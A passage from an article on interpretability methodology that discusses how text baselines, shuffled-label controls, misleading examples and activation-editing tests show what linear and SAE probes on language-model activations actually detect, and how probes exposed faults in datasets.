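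*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how little the random-label check rules out. Nabi trained logistic regressions on the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to separate 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions. The probe on the best layer reached an AUC of 1.00, while a probe on random labels reached 0.48. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached an AUC of 0.991. Its accuracy was 96%, against 99.75% for the activation probe, a difference of about 15 questions out of 400. Mathematics problems and factual questions use different words, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence that the model distinguishes reasoning from recall.

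Length was an even simpler shortcut in an earlier version of the dataset, where it alone gave an AUC of 0.994. Nabi rebuilt the dataset with more similar lengths, which lowered that AUC to 0.66. The study is small and uses one model, but its checks are easy enough for anyone to copy.

A good control is designed around a shortcut that the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predicted whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched (copied) into another run. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations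 and labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. All 50 probes outperformed their controls, so they must have used information beyond position.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, divided models' solutions to mathematical problems into eight kinds of step, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and probed the activations for the kind of step. A step's position and wording both help to identify its kind, since a final answer comes last and arithmetic contains digits. On Qwen3-8B, the average AUC was 0.718 for a classifier that saw only the position, 0.849 for the better of two word-count classifiers and 0.937 for the probe on the activations. On Gemma4-31B, the figures were 0.751, 0.802 and 0.899. The probe's lead over word counts was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, at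 0.041.

The probe also did well on steps containing vocabulary typical of a different kind of step, with an AUC of 0.919 on Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that it doesn't depend entirely on a few giveaway words, but weaker evidence that the model has an internal notion of "recalling a formula". When the researchers blocked the model's attention to earlier reasoning, the representations at the start of a step changed, so these activations carry information from earlier text that a word count of the step alone would miss. The labels, which GPT-5 assigned, are also uncertain. They matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled steps.

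Deliberately misleading examples make a stronger test. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for whether a user's request requires outside information, some processing, or an action that changes something. A prediction counts as correct only if all three yes-or-no labels are right, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. A separate set of 220 requests contained wording that suggested a wrong label. In one, the user asks how many cables appear in a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a request for live data, although the question contains the number.

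| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations, four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The activation probes beat the best text classifier by about 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests and by 20 to 24 on misleading ones. They have clearly learned something that the text classifiers have not. But their own scores drop by more than 30 points on misleading requests, so part of their accuracy on ordinary requests probably comes from the same cues the text classifiers use.

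All these text baselines are simple, and a stronger text classifier might close the gap. In principle one always could, because the text and the model's weights fully determine the activations. Beating word counts shows that the language model has processed the text in a useful way. A property closely correlated with the target can produce the same high selectivity as the target, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in describing high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property itself.

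### What activations add to a model's output

A probe that detects a model's mistakes may rely on information that is already visible in the model's answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* by first building the best detector they could without activations. It combined five logistic regressions, one each on the answer itself, its format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as the probability of each token and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added a probe on the activations as a sixth component and measured the change in AUC.

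In one task, the model had to recall the identifier of a known cyberattack technique or software weakness. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier missing from the official catalogues. The other task used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Without activations | Activations alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
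| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The activation probe has a much higher AUC on identifiers, above 0.9, but it adds far less there. All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The last one is overstated, because Llama tends to explain its choice and the detector had seen only the text of the chosen option. Giving the detector the whole response raised its AUC to 0.7689 and cut the gain to 0.0387.

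The gains on identifiers were small partly because the detector's AUC was already nearly perfect. On Qwen's identifiers it was 0.0111 short of 1, and the activations closed 14% of that gap. They also closed 14% of the gap on Llama's identifiers, 16% on Qwen's multiple-choice questions and 17% on Llama's once the detector had the whole response. By this measure the activations were about equally useful in all four cases. But a gain of 0.0016, as on Qwen's identifiers, is unlikely to justify storing and processing activations.

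Li and colleagues also trained several kinds of probe on the same Qwen activations, which few studies do. The gains in this table are over the same detector without activations:

| Probe | Identifiers, alone | Identifiers, gain | Multiple choice, alone | Multiple choice, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L2 | 0.948 | 0.0021 | 0.829 | 0.0289 |
| Logistic regression, L1 | 0.933 | 0.0017 | 0.803 | 0.0247 |
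| Neural network | 0.933 | 0.0024 | 0.783 | 0.0045 |
| XGBoost | 0.959 | 0.0021 | 0.809 | 0.0228 |

XGBoost is the best single probe on identifiers, but it adds no more to the detector than L2 logistic regression does. On the multiple-choice questions, L2 logistic regression is the best single probe and also adds the most to the detector, while the neural network's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The amount of data may be one reason, since flexible methods need more examples and there were 8,664 answers in the identifier task and 1,750 in the multiple-choice task. Tuning also matters. When the researchers searched a wider range of L1 penalties, the L1 probe's AUC on identifiers fell to 0.919.

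Memorisation could also explain XGBoost's lead. Whether an identifier exists never changes, and in the main experiment the same identifiers could appear in both training and test answers. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising an identifier and recalling its label, as probes do with words in Hewitt and Liang's control task. A classifier given only the identifiers in Qwen's answers had an AUC of 0.983, higher than any probe in the table. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how well the probes would work on identifiers that were not in the training set.

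Changing the probe's input affected the AUC more than changing the classifier did. When the researchers wrote a separate statement asserting that each identifier exists and probed the activations for that statement, the AUC rose from 0.944 to 0.978. The gain over the detector was still only 0.0043.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

In Choo and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 68.0% of the ordinary requests correctly when given four worked examples, while the probe labelled 94.0% correctly. They call this pattern "structured but silent". As with the numerals that Yuchi and colleagues studied, the probe had far more labelled examples than the model did, 1,600 against four. The gap also doesn't show whether the information affects which tool a model picks. Choo and colleagues say that testing this would require changing the activations and observing what the model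 then does.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing the probe's direction from the activations, or shifting them along it, and comparing the outputs before and after. If removing the direction for "this request needs outside information" means the model no longer searches the web when it should, that is evidence that the model relies on something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. A large shift can also push activations outside the range the model normally produces, and the resulting behaviour may then have little to do with the concept. Making a change of the same size along a random direction gives a useful comparison.

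The direction that best predicts a label may not be the right one to change in an experiment that alters the model's activations. In the earlier example of truth and an unrelated feature, the weights that separated the classes perfectly pointed 45 degrees away from the direction of truth. Such an experiment also requires a single direction to change. A linear probe provides one, which is a practical reason to use it apart from its accuracy.

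A probe's direction can also change while its AUC stays the same. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Probes separated mathematics from trivia with an AUC of 1.00 in both models, but the cosine between the two models' probe directions averaged only 0.445. The directions are still related, since random directions with the same number of dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025. But the AUC of a newly trained probe does not show whether the old direction would still work for monitoring or steering the new model.

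### Probes that exposed faults in the data

When a probe does well for the wrong reason, finding that reason can reveal a flaw in the dataset. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT-3.5 text. They noticed that a single SAE latent had an AUC of 0.82 on this task, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes took the last token's activation as input.

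Logistic regression led to the same discovery when Kantamneni and colleagues ran their trained probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that its highest scores fell on punctuation. The probe's AUC on the task was 0.975, so it had probably learned more than the final character, but that figure can't be taken as a measure of how well Gemma-2-9B's activations distinguish human from machine writing. Retraining the probe on texts trimmed to end in the same way would give a fairer measure.

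The other case is CoLA, the grammar dataset in which a vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. The researchers first suspected the labels when they looked at the latent that responds to ungrammatical text. It had an AUC of 0.76 on the task, and many of the sentences it seemed to misclassify were in fact ungrammatical. They later found that logistic regression led to the same suspicion.

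The latent's lead over logistic regression on the disputed sentences is less impressive than it sounds. With only two possible labels, the vote on a disputed sentence is always the opposite of the published label, so a probe that had learned the published labels perfectly would score zero. Logistic regression fitted thousands of weights to those labels and could learn any consistent errors in them, whereas the SAE learned its latent without labels.

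The two were about equally accurate over the whole sample, so a 30-point advantage on the disputed quarter would mean a deficit of about 10 points on the rest. The latent is useful for finding suspicious labels, but no better for judging grammar in general.

Researchers can run a similar check with logistic regression. They use cross-validation to score each text with a probe that was not trained on it, then read the texts whose labels the probe gives the lowest probability. Scoring the texts a probe was trained on would not work, because the probe has so many weights that it can reproduce their labels.

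*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that these faults were considerably easier to find with SAEs. Public tools already list the texts that activate each latent and describe it, so suspicious latents are quick to spot. The paper also says that logistic regression probably would not always reveal a shortcut. It produces a single score, and the highest-scoring texts mainly show the strongest influence on that score, while a list of latents can also show the second and third strongest. Smith and colleagues had a similar experience with the formatting differences in their data. The descriptions still need checking, however. For headlines published during Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent had an AUC of 0.78, but its description was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation. This could reflect a quirk of the data or a bad description.

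Peng and colleagues (2025) make the broader argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A supervised probe needs labels, so it can't look for a concept that nobody has thought of. The punctuation and the wrong grammar labels fall between known and unknown concepts, because the researchers had labels for the task but did not know about the fault. In both cases a latent led them to the fault first. They tried logistic regression only after they knew what to look for, so its success doesn't show that they would have found either fault by starting with it.
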